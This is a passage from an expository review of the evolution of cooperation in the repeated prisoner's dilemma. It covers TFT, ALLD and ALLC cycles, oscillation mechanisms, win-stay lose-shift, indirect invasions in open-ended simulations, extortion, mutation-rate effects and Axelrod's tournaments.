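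More rounds lower this barrier. With m rounds, TFT needs a share of about 1/(2m − 3). When β = 1 on average payoffs per round (equivalent to β = 0.1 on ten-round totals), a population of 50 playing three rounds spends only 9% of its time at TFT. A population of 1,000 spends 45% of its time there with ten rounds and 96.5% with a hundred. As the population size N grows, the share of time spent at TFT approaches 100% if the number of rounds grows at least as fast as √N, but not if the number of rounds is fixed.

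A small cost of playing TFT can make a population spend most of its time at ALLD. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) uses the same payoffs and sets this cost at c = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 from each of TFT's totals in the running example raises ALLC's chance of replacing TFT from 2% to 7.8%. With 50 players, the population then spends 61% of its time at ALLD and 36% at TFT. Under a Moran process with the 2005 payoffs, the same cost and fitness equal to payoff, the population still spends more time at TFT (about 54%) than at ALLD (about 42%). That process depends on ratios of payoffs, and lowering a total from 30 to 29.2 changes them only slightly. Whether a population mostly cooperates can thus depend on the update rule, even with the same payoffs.

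All these shares assume that mutations are very rare. Fudenberg and Imhof show that, at a small mutation rate, a population that is not all one strategy is nearly always a mixture of two, and mixtures of three are much rarer. The slowest takeover in the cycle, in which ALLC replaces TFT by drift, limits how high the mutation rate can be. In a population of 50, this takeover takes about 4,800 steps on average when it succeeds. The mutation rate must therefore be far below 1/4,800, or defectors will often appear during the drift. They can then spread through the ALLC players while some TFT players survive, and TFT may recover before ALLD takes over the whole population.

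More frequent mutation does not always reduce cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds high cooperation at intermediate mutation rates, even when b is only slightly above c. Mutation keeps introducing strategies that undermine a population of defectors, and diverse groups of cooperators withstand defection better than uniform ones.

### Three kinds of oscillation

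A graph of the three strategies rising and falling can come from three different mechanisms.

A **limit cycle** is a closed loop that nearby paths approach, so the population returns to the same rhythm after a small disturbance. Limit cycles arise from the deterministic equations, without chance events. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) cites a theorem that the replicator equation with three strategies has no limit cycles, whatever the payoffs. Adding mutation makes them possible.

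Toupo and colleagues assume an infinitely long game and allow only one kind of mutation at a time, such as TFT to ALLC. With the usual payoffs, let x be the share of ALLD, y the share of TFT and z the share of ALLC. The average payoffs per round are

- ALLD: 5 − 4x − 4y
- TFT: 3 − c − 2x
- ALLC: 3 − 3x.

For each of the six possible one-way mutations, some combinations of μ and c produce a stable limit cycle, always in the order ALLD, TFT, ALLC. The same is true of uniform mutation. The cycle therefore doesn't depend on mutants continually reintroducing all three strategies, or even on ALLD mutating into TFT.

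When the mutation is from TFT to ALLC, the cycle arises from a stable mixture of the three strategies. As μ and c change, this mixture becomes unstable and nearby paths spiral out to a small cycle. The cycle grows until it touches a saddle point, a mixture that attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others, and then disappears. The population moves very slowly near the saddle point, so the period gets longer and longer just before this happens. Universal defection is also stable throughout this range, so the starting mixture determines whether an infinite population cycles or ends up all defecting.

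**Quasi-cycles** are oscillations sustained by chance events. Suppose the deterministic equations have a stable mixture that the population approaches in a spiral. After a small disturbance, the population circles the mixture with period 2π/ω, and the disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−at). In a finite population, random copying keeps creating new disturbances, so the oscillations continue. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* derives the strength of the oscillations at each frequency for the 2005 game and compares their size under different update rules.

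Galla found the same mechanism in a model of two people who learn from each other's past choices among ALLC, ALLD and TFT. The randomness arises because each player sees only a small sample of the other's choices before adjusting. The amplitude of the oscillations is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The predicted frequencies matched simulations well for moderate and large samples, and reasonably well even for samples of ten. This supports the general mechanism but does not test what happens in a population of a given size.

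The three-state chain moves in rare jumps. The population stays at one strategy until a mutant happens to take over, so the cycle has no regular period. The length of each stay is roughly exponentially distributed, so about 5% of stays last more than three times the average, and nearly 10% last less than a tenth of it.

| | Limit cycle | Quasi-cycle | Rare jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of swings | does not shrink as N grows | shrinks like 1/√N | from almost 0 to almost 100% |
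| Timing | nearly regular, more so in large populations | a typical period, but with varying size and timing | very irregular |
| Typical period | depends on payoffs and mutation rate, not N | about 2π/ω, almost independent of N | proportional to 1/μ, and also depends on N |

*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* treats the 2005 paper's simulated oscillations as quasi-cycles, while Toupo and colleagues relate them to limit cycles that the 2005 paper found in the deterministic equations. The calculation of time shares above uses rare jumps. Quasi-cycles, limit cycles and rare jumps can all occur in the same model at different settings, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the others. In particular, TFT's large share of time in the three-state chain is not evidence of a limit cycle.

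### Telling them apart in simulation output

A single plot is often not enough to distinguish a cycle from a stable mixture. In Galla's model, learning from very small samples produced nearly the whole range of mixtures whether the deterministic equations had a cycle or a stable mixture. The difference became clear only with larger samples.

The most useful check is to solve the deterministic equations at the simulation's settings, starting from several mixtures. A limit cycle is possible if some paths settle into a loop, while a quasi-cycle is more likely if the paths spiral into a stable mixture. Rerunning the simulation with four times as many players should then halve the swings of a quasi-cycle but leave those of a limit cycle about the same. The halving applies only while the swings are small enough to stay away from mixtures in which a strategy has died out.

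Plotting how often the population visits each mixture also helps. In a large population, a limit cycle appears as a ring, a quasi-cycle as a single cloud around the stable mixture, and rare jumps as three concentrations at the uniform states. The ring may have dense patches where the cycle is slow, and these slow stretches could look like jumps in a plot against time. Cutting the mutation rate tenfold distinguishes a slow cycle from rare jumps, because the time between rare jumps should become about ten times as long. The period of a limit cycle or quasi-cycle may also change, but there is no reason for it to change by that factor.

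Plotting only the average of many runs can hide an oscillation. Quasi-cycles in different runs soon drift out of phase, so their average settles down even though every run keeps oscillating. In Galla's simulations, the average of 100 runs closely followed the deterministic path to a fixed mixture. Researchers therefore need to measure the size and frequency of the oscillations within each run before averaging.

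### Adding win-stay, lose-shift

Mistakes change the cycle because they give ALLC an advantage over TFT. In a very long game with rare errors, two TFT players average (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per round because they retaliate, while ALLC earns nearly 3 against TFT. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) prove in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that, with errors and rare mutation, a large population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT spends almost all its time at ALLD. As the population grows, the chances of ALLC replacing TFT and of ALLD replacing ALLC stay above some positive level, but the chance of TFT replacing ALLD falls exponentially.

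They then add *win-stay, lose-shift* (WSLS), which repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. If one of two WSLS players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Against ALLC, a WSLS player who defects by mistake earns T and keeps defecting. ALLC therefore earns less than WSLS and cannot drift into a WSLS population as it does into a TFT population.

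WSLS is vulnerable to ALLD because it cooperates with ALLD every other round. In the donation game, ALLD therefore earns b/2 per round against WSLS, while WSLS earns b − c against itself. WSLS can keep defectors out only if b − c > b/2, or b/c > 2. Without TFT, WSLS needs a higher ratio to win in the long run, because WSLS mutants must also displace ALLD. The ratio must then exceed 3, or a somewhat higher value under strong selection.

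With all four strategies present, the threshold falls to 2. TFT breaks up populations of defectors and WSLS then takes over, so TFT makes cooperation easier to establish without becoming common itself. Imhof and colleagues calculated the shares below for 10,000 players with c = 1. The last three columns also include *generous tit-for-tat* (GTFT), which here forgives a defection with probability 1/10.

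| b | ALLD | WSLS | ALLD, with GTFT | WSLS, with GTFT | GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 0.8% | 35.9% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| 2.0 | 92.0% | 6.1% | 30.3% | 2.0% | 67.4% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 96.5% | 3.4% | 94.5% | 2.1% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

WSLS wins at high benefits whether or not GTFT is present. But at low benefits, adding GTFT changes a population dominated by ALLD into one that mostly cooperates. This effect depends on how forgiving GTFT is. If it forgives half of all defections, ALLD makes up 98% of the population at b = 1.5.

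WSLS does poorly under the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the ten-round example, ALLD earns five 5s and five 1s against WSLS, a total of 30, which is also what WSLS earns against itself. Once some defectors are present, they also earn 10 against each other while WSLS earns 5 against them, so WSLS cannot keep them out. Lowering the temptation from 5 to 4 reduces ALLD's total against WSLS to 25, so WSLS can then keep out defectors when they are rare.

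Simulations with wider sets of strategies also found that WSLS does well. Nowak and Sigmund (1993, *Nature*) reported its success in evolving populations of strategies that cooperate with various probabilities. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) finds that it works best among rules based on both players' last moves when cooperating reduces a player's own payoff only slightly. However, if players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, WSLS no longer corrects mistakes, and the successful cooperative strategies in the simulations of *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* include generous tit-for-tat instead.

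## Simulations with an open-ended supply of strategies

The cycles described so far involve at most five strategies, all chosen in advance. A program can instead let mutation produce almost any rule for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theory shows that if players make no mistakes and the number of rounds is uncertain, any strategy that evolution finds can be displaced by another.

### Every equilibrium has a way out

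Selten and Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that no strategy in this game is evolutionarily stable. When a strategy plays against itself, it uses only a small part of its rule. TFT players never defect against each other, for example, so how they would respond to a defection makes no difference among them. A mutant that responds differently is therefore neutral.

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves a stronger result about *equilibria*, meaning strategies that are best replies to themselves. If the game is likely enough to continue after each round, there is a path of indirect invasion out of every equilibrium. An earlier version, *In and Out of Equilibrium* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2010), also states that these paths generally lead both to more cooperation and to less.

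A cooperative equilibrium depends on a threat to punish defectors. Nobody carries out the threat while everyone cooperates, so a mutant that lacks it is neutral. Once that mutant is common enough, defectors can exploit it, as when a population moves from TFT through ALLC to ALLD. In a population of defectors, a mutant that would reward cooperation is also neutral, because nobody cooperates. Once it is common enough, a strategy that initiates cooperation earns more than the defectors.

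García and van Veelen's example of the second kind starts at ALLD and uses two relatives of tit-for-tat. *Suspicious tit-for-tat* (STFT) defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. *Cooperate-tit-for-tat* (CTFT) cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent. With the running example's payoffs and a game that continues with probability 0.9 after each round (ten rounds on average), the expected totals are:

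| | against ALLD | against STFT | against CTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 10 | 10 | 17.6 |
| STFT | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| CTFT | 8.1 | 27 | 30 |

In a population of defectors, STFT does as well as ALLD. A lone CTFT player does worse than the residents if they all play ALLD, but better once about 10% of them play STFT. In a population of 100, roughly one STFT mutant in ten spreads that far by chance. CTFT then spreads until it makes up about 89% of the population, with STFT making up the rest, and nearly every round is cooperative. In a TFT population, only about one ALLC mutant in 45 spreads far enough by chance for defectors to invade.

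The theorem has limits. If players sometimes make mistakes, every possible history occurs now and then, so a mutant that would respond differently to one of them is no longer exactly neutral. Robert Boyd showed in 1989 that some strategies can then be evolutionarily stable. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) discusses what happens if complicated rules have their payoffs slightly reduced. ALLD becomes stable, because any other rule that would otherwise do as well against it is more complicated and so earns less. But when mistakes are very rare or the payoff reductions very small, such mutants are almost neutral and can still drift.

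The theorem also shows only that a path exists. Van Veelen and Garcia point out that the two mutants it requires could be so rare among all possible strategies that they would practically never arise. Simulation is the natural way to find out whether they are that rare.

### Encoding strategies and their mutations

The way a program represents strategies determines which ones can appear and which are likely to appear next. In 1987 the political scientist Robert Axelrod encoded each strategy as a string of 70 bits, any of which a mutation could flip. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 64 possible histories of the last three rounds, and one bit gives the response to each. The other six bits cover the start of the game.

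Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model lets a strategy's memory grow to a history of up to five moves. One type of mutation duplicates the strategy's table of responses, with one copy for each possible value of an additional earlier move. The new strategy plays the same as the old one until a later mutation changes one of the copies. Duplication is therefore neutral, but it allows later mutations to produce strategies that the shorter table could not express.

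A third method uses *finite automata*. An automaton has internal states, each of which specifies a move and which state comes next if the opponent cooperates or defects. TFT needs two states and ALLD one. Mutations can add a state, delete a state, change a state's move or redirect a transition. To turn ALLD into STFT, mutation must add a cooperative state and a transition that leads to it when the opponent cooperates, and neither change affects play among defectors. García and van Veelen favour automata because, with no limit on the number of states, they can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as desired.

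Strategies can also consist of probabilities. A *memory-one* strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, and sometimes a fifth for the first move. In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) treat the five probabilities as genes, and a mutation replaces one of them with a random number between 0 and 1.

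| | What a strategy is | Length of run, in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod, 1987 | 70 bits | 50–150 |
| Lindgren, 1991 | response table with growing memory | up to 90,000 |
| Fogel, 1993 | automaton with up to 8 states | mostly 200, a few up to 1,000 |
| Iliopoulos and colleagues | five probabilities | about 5,000 |

Run length matters because indirect invasions are slow. A larger population produces more neutral mutants, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. These effects cancel, so if μ is the rate of neutral mutations per player per generation, a neutral mutant takes over about once every 1/μ generations in a population of any size, or once every 10,000 generations at μ = 0.0001. When each generation is a random draw from the previous one, the takeover lasts about 2N generations in a population of N players, or 200 generations for 100 players.

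David Fogel's runs started with 100 defectors, and cooperation emerged through strategies much like TFT. The usual run lasted only 200 generations, which left time for at most one change of regime. García and van Veelen note that these runs were too short to show whether cooperation would later collapse. A short run that starts with defectors is likely to end in its first cooperative period, which is easy to mistake for the final outcome. Axelrod did see cooperation collapse and recover within 150 generations, but his population had only 20 players, so chance had a large effect.

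### Testing the theory

García and van Veelen designed their 2018 simulation to match the theorem's assumptions. It has no limit on the size of the automata and starts with everyone playing ALLD. In each generation, players meet in random pairs. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.75, so it lasts four rounds on average. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each member of the next generation copies a member of the current one with probability proportional to payoff, then mutates with probability 0.0001. In populations of 512 and 1,024 players, the average payoff swings between the levels for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

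To explain these swings, we need to know which strategies the population is using, but the raw output is full of mutants that soon die out. García and van Veelen therefore label each generation with the smallest set of strategies that covers at least 90% of the population, listed from most to least common. If 65% of players use A, 30% use B and 5% use C, the label is AB. If 93% use A, the label is A.

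The program then reads the sequence of labels. For example, the sequence A, AB, BA, B, BC counts as an indirect invasion if A is an equilibrium, B is neutral against A, and C has an advantage against B. Several neutral mutants in a row followed by an advantageous one also count as a single indirect invasion. If the population leaves the equilibrium through a mutant that has a disadvantage, the program counts this as a different kind of exit.

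The 90% threshold is a compromise. The program would count every short-lived mutant as a departure if the threshold were close to 100%, and would miss populations that settle into a stable mixture if it were as low as 50%.

The program must also decide whether a strategy is an equilibrium, and it cannot try out every possible opponent. But an opponent of a fixed automaton faces a problem for one player, which is to choose the best move for each of the automaton's states. If V(i) is the most the opponent can expect to earn from state i onward, then

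V(i) = the larger, over the opponent's two moves, of [payoff this round + δ × V(next state)].

Starting from low guesses and applying this equation repeatedly gives the right values. With δ = 0.75 and the payoffs above, an opponent facing TFT when it is about to cooperate does best by cooperating throughout, which earns 12. Defecting first and playing optimally afterwards earns 10.75. TFT also earns 12 against itself, so it is an equilibrium. When TFT is about to defect, the best reply is again to cooperate, which earns 9. STFT starts in this state and earns only 4 against itself, so it is not an equilibrium. Its arrival makes an ALLD population vulnerable.

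García and van Veelen find that large populations spend almost all their time at equilibria. Their estimate of this time is a lower bound, because the test for equilibrium only works when a single strategy dominates. They also find that indirect invasions account for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Small populations fit the theory less well because even disadvantageous mutants can take over by chance.

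This answers the worry that the paths might be too rare to matter, at least when mutations are rare. García and van Veelen also argue that cleverer strategies would make little difference, since the theorem applies to any strategy a computer can run. That conclusion follows for the existence of cycles, but not for the share of time spent cooperating, which they agree depends on how new strategies arise.

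### Why studies named different winners

TFT won Axelrod's computer tournaments, which had a fixed list of entrants. Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulations favored WSLS instead, but they allowed only memory-one strategies and included mistakes. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues varied only the set of allowed strategies. Their populations have 100 players, mutations are rare, players make a mistake in 1% of moves, and b is 1.

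With only the four deterministic rules that respond to the opponent's last move, and a cost of 0.6, the population spends 62% of its time at ALLD and 27% at TFT. With all 16 deterministic memory-one rules, ALLD's share falls to 27%. *Grim trigger*, which cooperates until a defection occurs and then defects forever, is second at 22%. A single mistake between two grim trigger players leads to permanent defection. At a cost of 0.2, WSLS is the most common of the 16 rules, but its share is only 26%. If strategies can respond to the opponent's last move with any probability, generous tit-for-tat does well at low costs. The leading strategy depends on the cost and on which strategies the program allows, and the population still spends much of its time at other strategies.

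In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) found a similar contrast when the number of rounds is fixed. Defection from the first round is the only equilibrium in both strategy sets they studied. With the first set, the population always settles at this equilibrium if mutation is rare enough, but with the second it can instead cycle among different mixtures of strategies.

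To find the strategy that evolution approaches, Iliopoulos and colleagues followed lines of descent in 80 runs and averaged them. On a grid of 1,024 players with low mutation and turnover, the average strategy cooperates with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation, 0.23 after being exploited, 0.32 after exploiting the other player and 0.45 after mutual defection. Mutants draw each probability from 32,768 evenly spaced values, so mutation almost never produces an exact 0 or 1, and a deterministic strategy needs five of them. It is therefore unsurprising that none of the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies ever appeared, a result they stress. Averaging over runs would also hide any cycles that were not synchronized across runs. The result is better read as a description of how populations play on average than as a winning strategy.

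#### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered memory-one strategies that fix a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Some of them are *extortionate*, meaning that they guarantee their user the larger share of any gains. For example, take a very long donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. An extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates and never after the opponent defects. If the opponent cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 5y/7 of them. The payoffs per round are then

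- extortioner: 3y − 5y/7 = 16y/7
- opponent: 3 × 5y/7 − y = 8y/7.

The extortioner always earns exactly twice as much as the opponent, who can still only raise its own payoff by cooperating more.

Extortion works well against one opponent who adapts, but poorly in a population. Two extortioners soon stop cooperating and earn nothing from each other, while an ALLC player earns 8/7 against an extortioner, so extortioners cannot keep out cooperators. But they can help end a period of defection. Among defectors, an extortioner earns 0 like everyone else, so it is a neutral mutant. Once extortioners exceed 7/15 of the population, even ALLC can invade. As García and van Veelen summarize the evolutionary work on these strategies, extortion can act as a catalyst for cooperation but is never a stable outcome.

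### Adding a little population structure

In 2010 van Veelen and Garcia expected a population that keeps cycling to be reasonably cooperative on average. But in the simulations in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012), where any finite automaton could appear as a mutant, populations with repetition alone spent substantially more time defecting than cooperating. Adding a small amount of *assortment*, a tendency to meet players with the same strategy, led to high levels of cooperation based on conditional strategies.

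The running example shows why a small amount of assortment can be enough. Suppose a player meets someone with the same strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A rare TFT player among defectors then earns 30r + 9(1 − r), which exceeds the defectors' 10 when r is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. With that much assortment, TFT can get past its threshold without relying on chance. In a single round with the same payoffs, cooperators need r above 1/3 to invade and above 1/2 to keep defectors out.

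Assortment does less to prevent cooperation from collapsing. With r = 0.05, defectors can invade a mixture of TFT and ALLC once ALLC's share exceeds 47%, compared with 44% without assortment. In this example, a little assortment raises average cooperation mainly by shortening the periods of defection. With an open-ended supply of strategies, cooperation can also collapse in other ways, which assortment may affect differently.

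### Which mutants appear

*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) compares two mutation schemes for the same nine strategies. One of the nine is a version of tit-for-tat that updates its beliefs about the opponent. Raising its chance of being the next mutant from 1/9 to 1/2 increases cooperation in one version of the game. This is unsurprising, because the change introduces cooperative mutants more often.

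*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, by Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, shows that when mutations are rare, defection prevails among unconditional defectors (ALLD), generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and unconditional cooperators (ALLC). But if a second copy of ALLD replaces ALLC, so that two thirds of mutants are defectors, the population cooperates at every low mutation rate. ALLC harms cooperation more than the extra defectors do because GTFT can keep defectors out but cannot keep ALLC from drifting in.

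When strategies consist of probabilities, the distribution from which mutants are drawn also affects the outcome. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) sets each probability close to 0 in a third of cases, close to 1 in a third, and to a random value in between in the rest. One memory-one mutant in 81 is then practically WSLS. If all values were equally likely, only one in 100 million would have all four probabilities within 0.01 of WSLS's. Nowak reports that the uniform distribution greatly reduces the payoffs that populations reach.

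### How often mutants appear

Most work on repeated games has assumed that mutations are rare. Tkadlec and colleagues varied the mutation rate in populations of 100 players, whose probability of cooperating depends on the opponent's last move. At a rate of 1, everyone plays at random and half of all moves are cooperative. As the rate falls, cooperation first drops nearly to zero, then jumps to nearly 100% at a rate of around 0.1, and then declines again, approaching zero at around 0.0001. The best rates for cooperation are between 0.01 and 0.03, or a little higher for memory-one strategies.

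They explain the peak with ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten. With b = 1 and c = 0.7, cooperation is about 90% for mutation rates between 0.025 and 0.06, while practically everyone defects at rates below 0.004. Frequent mutation introduces several GTFT players at once into a population of defectors, which helps GTFT get past its threshold. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, which gives GTFT an advantage over ALLC, because GTFT loses only 0.07 per round against a defector while ALLC loses 0.7. If 1% of the population always defects, ALLC earns 0.0063 less per round than GTFT on average. At the selection intensity they used (β = 10), the closed form for constant advantages gives ALLC about a 0.01% chance of taking over 100 GTFT players, compared with 1% if the two strategies were neutral.

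Nowak found a much stronger effect in larger populations, using memory-one and memory-two strategies in an infinitely repeated game. With 1,000 players and strong selection, a donation game with a cost close to the benefit gives these results:

| Mutation rate | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|
| below 0.0001 | more in defection than in cooperation |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | nearly all in cooperation |
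| above 0.05 | nearly all at intermediate levels |

Large populations reached high cooperation even when the cost of cooperating was 99.7% of the benefit. Higher mutation rates shortened periods of defection at every population size. In populations of 100, they also shortened periods of cooperation. In populations of 500 and 1,000, cooperation lasted as long or longer, until mutation became so frequent that it overwhelmed selection.

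Different mutation rates help explain why this appears to contradict García and van Veelen, who regard the collapse of cooperation as inescapable. Their simulation of 1,024 players produces about one mutant every ten generations, while Nowak's standard setting for 1,000 players produces ten per generation. At García and van Veelen's mutation rate of 0.0001, Nowak's populations also spend a lot of time defecting. Nowak finds that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift toward being too lenient, which is the first half of an indirect invasion. Such invasions are still possible in large, diverse populations, but they rarely happen. These populations sustain a changing community of cooperative strategies, so this is not evidence that a single strategy wins.

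Iliopoulos and colleagues had concluded the opposite about mutation. In their simulations, raising the mutation rate switched populations from cooperation to defection, both on a grid and in well-mixed populations. They argue that reciprocity only benefits players who can rely on meeting the kinds of strategies they have adapted to, and mutation makes opponents less predictable. Higher turnover had the same effect, since it shortens the games. These findings may be compatible with the later ones, because cooperation also collapses in Tkadlec and colleagues' model when mutation becomes too frequent. Iliopoulos and colleagues may have observed only mutation rates above the one at which cooperation peaks. Their mutants also had uniformly distributed probabilities, which Nowak found to be unfavorable.

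Whether mutation helps cooperation seems to depend on repeated play. *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (2026) studies players who recognize each other by a visible trait instead of by past behaviour. In this setting, more mutation of strategies always raises the benefit needed for cooperation, because it breaks the link between sharing a trait and sharing a strategy. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) finds that cooperation in finite populations can fall, rise, or fall and then rise as mutation increases. These rises are only shifts toward random play, so an increase in cooperation from 10% to 40% could come from mutation alone, even while selection opposes cooperation. Random play cannot explain the cooperation levels near 100% in the simulations by Nowak and by Tkadlec and colleagues.

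### Does longer memory help?

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that strategies with long memories promote cooperation better than strategies with short ones, and derives general conditions for cooperation on any network. Nowak's results suggest that whether longer memory helps depends on the game. In large populations with frequent mutation, memory-one strategies can reach the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested if they can use intermediate probabilities of cooperating. If each probability has to be close to 0 or 1, memory-one strategies usually don't reach the maximum, but memory-two strategies still do.

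Longer memory makes a clearer difference in snowdrift games where taking turns pays more than steady cooperation. Two players can take turns by swapping roles every round or by holding their roles for long periods. Memory-one populations that start with random strategies tend to evolve toward holding. But the holding strategies that share the gains efficiently are usually not stable, so less efficient ones replace them. Swapping strategies then cannot invade, which Nowak calls the "Hold-trap". Populations that start with swapping strategies avoid the trap, so memory-one players can take turns efficiently, but they usually do not evolve to do so. With two rounds of memory, there are many stable and efficient ways to take turns, and the simulated populations consistently evolved one.

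## Tournaments and populations drawn from a fixed list of strategies

A researcher can collect strategies that other people have written as programs and run them against each other, rather than generating them by mutation. Robert Axelrod did this twice around 1980, and the results made tit-for-tat famous.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes both tournaments. For the first, game theorists and other academics sent in 14 programs. Axelrod added one that cooperates at random half the time, then paired every program with every other and with a copy of itself. Each match lasted 200 rounds at the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points.

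The top eight programs were all *nice*, Axelrod's term for programs that don't defect first, at least until the last couple of rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, so their order depended on what they earned against the rest, mainly against two programs that Axelrod calls kingmakers. One of these, Downing, estimates how its opponent responds to cooperation and to defection, and picks whatever pays best in the long run. Its initial estimates are for an opponent that doesn't respond at all, so it defects in the first two rounds. TFT retaliates and forgives promptly, which soon led Downing to cooperate, and TFT earned 597 points against it. Four of the other nice programs earned between 158 and 207 against Downing.

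Axelrod sent these results to everyone who considered entering the second tournament, which attracted 62 programs from six countries. TFT won again. In his report on the first tournament, Axelrod had pointed out that *tit-for-two-tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered this strategy in the second tournament, and it came 24th. Other entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One such program, Tester, defects in the first round and soon settles into defecting every other round if the opponent never retaliates. Tit-for-two-tats never faces two consecutive defections from Tester, so it keeps cooperating and earns about 1.5 points per round to Tester's 4. Tester came only 46th because it did badly against many other programs.

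### Ecological simulation

Axelrod then considered what would happen if people kept resubmitting the programs that did well. All programs start with equal shares of a large population, and in each generation

new share = old share × (program's average score / population's average score).

This is a version of the replicator equation with separate generations. It needs no further matches, because the tournament has already produced a score for every pair. TFT led from the start, and after 1,000 generations it was still growing faster than any other program. Harrington, the only program in the top 15 that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were disappearing, and by generation 1,000 it had died out too.

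Something similar happens in the ten-round example. In a tournament with self-play, ALLD wins with 74 points to TFT's 69 and ALLC's 60. Starting from equal shares, ALLD grows to 41% of the population by generation 4. By then ALLC has shrunk from 33% to 20%, so ALLD has fewer players to exploit. ALLD then falls below 1% by generation 18, and the population settles at about 86% TFT and 14% ALLC.

*New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) reports the same reversal among all 32 deterministic rules that use both players' last moves. ALLD won the tournament but did poorly in the ecological simulation, where grim trigger, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift did well. Entering every rule of one kind avoids hand-picking the strategies, but the result still depends on the list. For example, four of the 32 rules behave exactly like ALLD.

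Axelrod calls this kind of simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because no new strategies appear. It also has no drift, so the final mixture of TFT and ALLC in the ten-round example never changes. In a finite population with mutation, ALLC's share would drift until defectors could return. An ecological simulation can show that TFT continues to do well as weaker programs disappear, but not whether TFT would keep out strategies that nobody submitted. Axelrod added mutation later, in the 1987 model with 70-bit strategies.

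### How one entrant can change the winner

Suppose someone adds grim trigger to the ten-round tournament. It cooperates with ALLC, TFT and a copy of itself in every round. Against ALLD, it loses the first round and then defects.

| | Total before | Points from grim trigger | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 74 | 14 | 88 |
| TFT | 69 | 30 | 99 |
| ALLC | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Grim trigger | – | 30 | 99 |

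ALLD drops from first place to last, although the three original strategies earn exactly what they did before from each other.

One entrant also determined the winner of Axelrod's first tournament. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. Tit-for-Tat (TFT) won with 7,568 points over its 15 matches, and a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi came second with 7,507. TFT scored 597 points against a program by Graaskamp, while the runner-up scored only 310 against it. Without Graaskamp's program, Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won by 7,197 to 6,971.

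Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending the winner of each group to a final. They worked out the result for every possible division. TFT reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. The finalists were mostly nice, so TFT's ability to score well against programs that weren't nice no longer helped it. If the winner were the program that outscored the most opponents, TFT would come last, because it never outscores any opponent. But that criterion seems a poor fit for this game, since ALLD can never lose a match.

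The payoffs probably matter too. Rapoport and colleagues suggest trying T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, values that keep the game a prisoner's dilemma. TFT would then lose as many points from a single unprovoked defection as it gains from 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. They did not run this tournament, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

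### Rebuilding the second tournament

Axelrod tested TFT's robustness by giving different groups of entries more weight in six hypothetical versions of the second tournament. TFT won five and came second in the other. All six used only the original entries, so they did not test TFT against any other strategies.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this with the original code in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The code for the first tournament is lost. The entries to the second survive in a single Fortran file on a University of Michigan web page, but the final program that ran the matches does not. The researchers removed the web formatting, made the few changes that modern compilers require, and wrote a Python program that calls each entry once per round. The program gives the entry the opponent's last move, the round number, both scores and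 a random number, and the entry returns its next move. The researchers therefore didn't have to guess from verbal descriptions how a strategy worked. They ran the matches on Axelrod-Python, an open-source library with more than 200 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Axelrod played five matches between each pair, with an average length of 151 rounds, but listed only four of the lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308. The fifth must have been about 156.

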